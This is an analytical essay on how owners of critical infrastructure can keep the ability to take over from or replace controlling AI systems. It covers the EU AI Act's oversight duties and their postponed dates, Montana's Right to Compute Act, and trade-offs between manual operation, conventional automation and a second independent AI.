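The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties for critical infrastructure do not apply yet. Article 11 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation. This is mainly for regulators, so an owner who wants it for a handover should require it in the contract. Article 13 requires instructions for use, and Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee and stop safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority. None of these articles requires operators to show that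 they can run the plant without the AI. For example, a cabin's AI could stop safely, as Article 14 requires, and still leave the crew unable to restart the air supply.

These duties were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety laws, such as machinery, and describes a grace period for some existing systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that a narrower definition of "safety component" also takes effect on 2 August 2028. Owners should check which definition covers their equipment, since the Act treats infrastructure AI as high-risk only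 if it is a safety component.

Montana nearly required operators to demonstrate that they were ready to take over from AI. As introduced, *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a plan for operating without AI and review it every year. Legislators removed the shutdown requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

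As passed, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirms that owners write this policy after they deploy the AI, and that a plan prepared under federal requirements counts instead. The law covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", but does not define that term. It also excludes AI meant for narrow procedural tasks, so a supplier might argue that AI that adjusts a valve is exempt.

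| Text | Force | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 guidance | Voluntary | Manual skills, a way to bypass the AI, and thresholds for reverting |
| EU AI Act | Binding, from December 2027 for stand-alone infrastructure systems | Documentation, instructions and competent oversight |
| Montana's law as enacted | Binding now | A written policy |
| Montana's bill as introduced | Never became law | Return to human control and a tested plan to operate without AI |
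| NUREG-0711 | Guidance for NRC reviewers | Performance tests of people and control room together |

An owner could meet the duties in both laws as described here without ever switching the AI off. A contract can require more, for example by withholding the supplier's last payment until the crew have run the cabin for 30 days.

### Whether people should take over at all

There are good reasons to doubt this effort's assumption that people ought to be able to run the system. They may do the job worse than the AI. Google's cooling AI beat the plant's earlier performance by about 30%, and volunteers in a simulated cabin let the air drift out of range more often as they controlled more of the system by hand. People do even worse in emergencies. Sharma and Pursiainen cite research showing that people under stress misjudge more, attend to fewer things and tolerate less complexity. An owner who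 gives control to a tired crew because human control feels safer may cause an accident.

Human operators can't manually control some other systems, such as those that balance an electricity grid within milliseconds. Drills can't change that, and requiring every system to have a manual mode would exclude some useful equipment.

Keeping operators permanently ready is also expensive. At a waterworks with five shifts of four operators, an hour of practice a week for each person would take 1,040 hours a year, and 59 one-hour drills a year for each shift would take another 1,180. Together that is more than one full-time job, not counting the cost of a simulator or an engineer who can change the program. A city's waterworks can probably afford this, but the expense is harder to justify for a small office building, where it would prevent only a few uncomfortable days.

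The alternative is to depend on the AI, which carries risks that don't show up while it works. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI is weakest in novel crises, where events go beyond its training, although they conclude that human judgement isn't enough on its own either. Many plants may also use the same model. If an update introduces a fault, they could all need their operators on the same day, and outside experts could help only a few of them. A supplier can close, raise its prices or end support while the plant still has 20 years to run. An owner whose staff can't run the plant without the product has little bargaining power and perhaps no safe way to stop using it.

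These risks are a reason to make sure a plant can run without this particular AI, but they don't show that people must move every valve themselves. For most plants, the best replacement is simpler conventional automation, which can handle the fast control loops while people choose setpoints, make repairs and watch for situations its rules don't cover. It may use more energy, and someone still has to test and update it. The crew could pass the 30-day stage using this automation, so handing over to humans is less demanding than critics sometimes assume.

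An independent second AI is more attractive where conventional rules perform badly. Suppose each AI mishandles 1% of faults. If their failures were independent, both would mishandle the same fault 0.01% of the time. But if 10% of each AI's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same faulty sensor or misleading manual, that rises to about 0.11%, or 11 times as often. Two models from different suppliers may have learned from much the same data, so owners should give both the same planted faults and measure how often they fail together.

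Extra copies of one system help much less. The three flight computers in NASA's habitat test ran identical software and compared their commands, which protects against a broken computer or corrupted data. But a mistake in the software would make all three issue the same wrong command. When two different AIs disagree, something else has to decide between them. An interlock can do this for clear limits, such as the maximum pressure for opening the oxygen valve. For anything subtler, the crew has to decide, and they need to understand enough to do so.

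A second AI also leaves the owner dependent on AI. That is reasonable if the owner is worried about one supplier failing, but not if a shared security flaw or a legal ban might force the owner to withdraw both models.

If a plant can stop safely, its operators may only need to be able to shut it down and restart it with a specialist's help. An office building can safely stop its ventilation because people can open the windows. A cabin in orbit can do so only while a docked ship can take everyone home. A crew on the way to Mars can't leave, so they need conventional automation that they have run for weeks without the AI, the skill to repair it, and at least two people aboard who can change its program.
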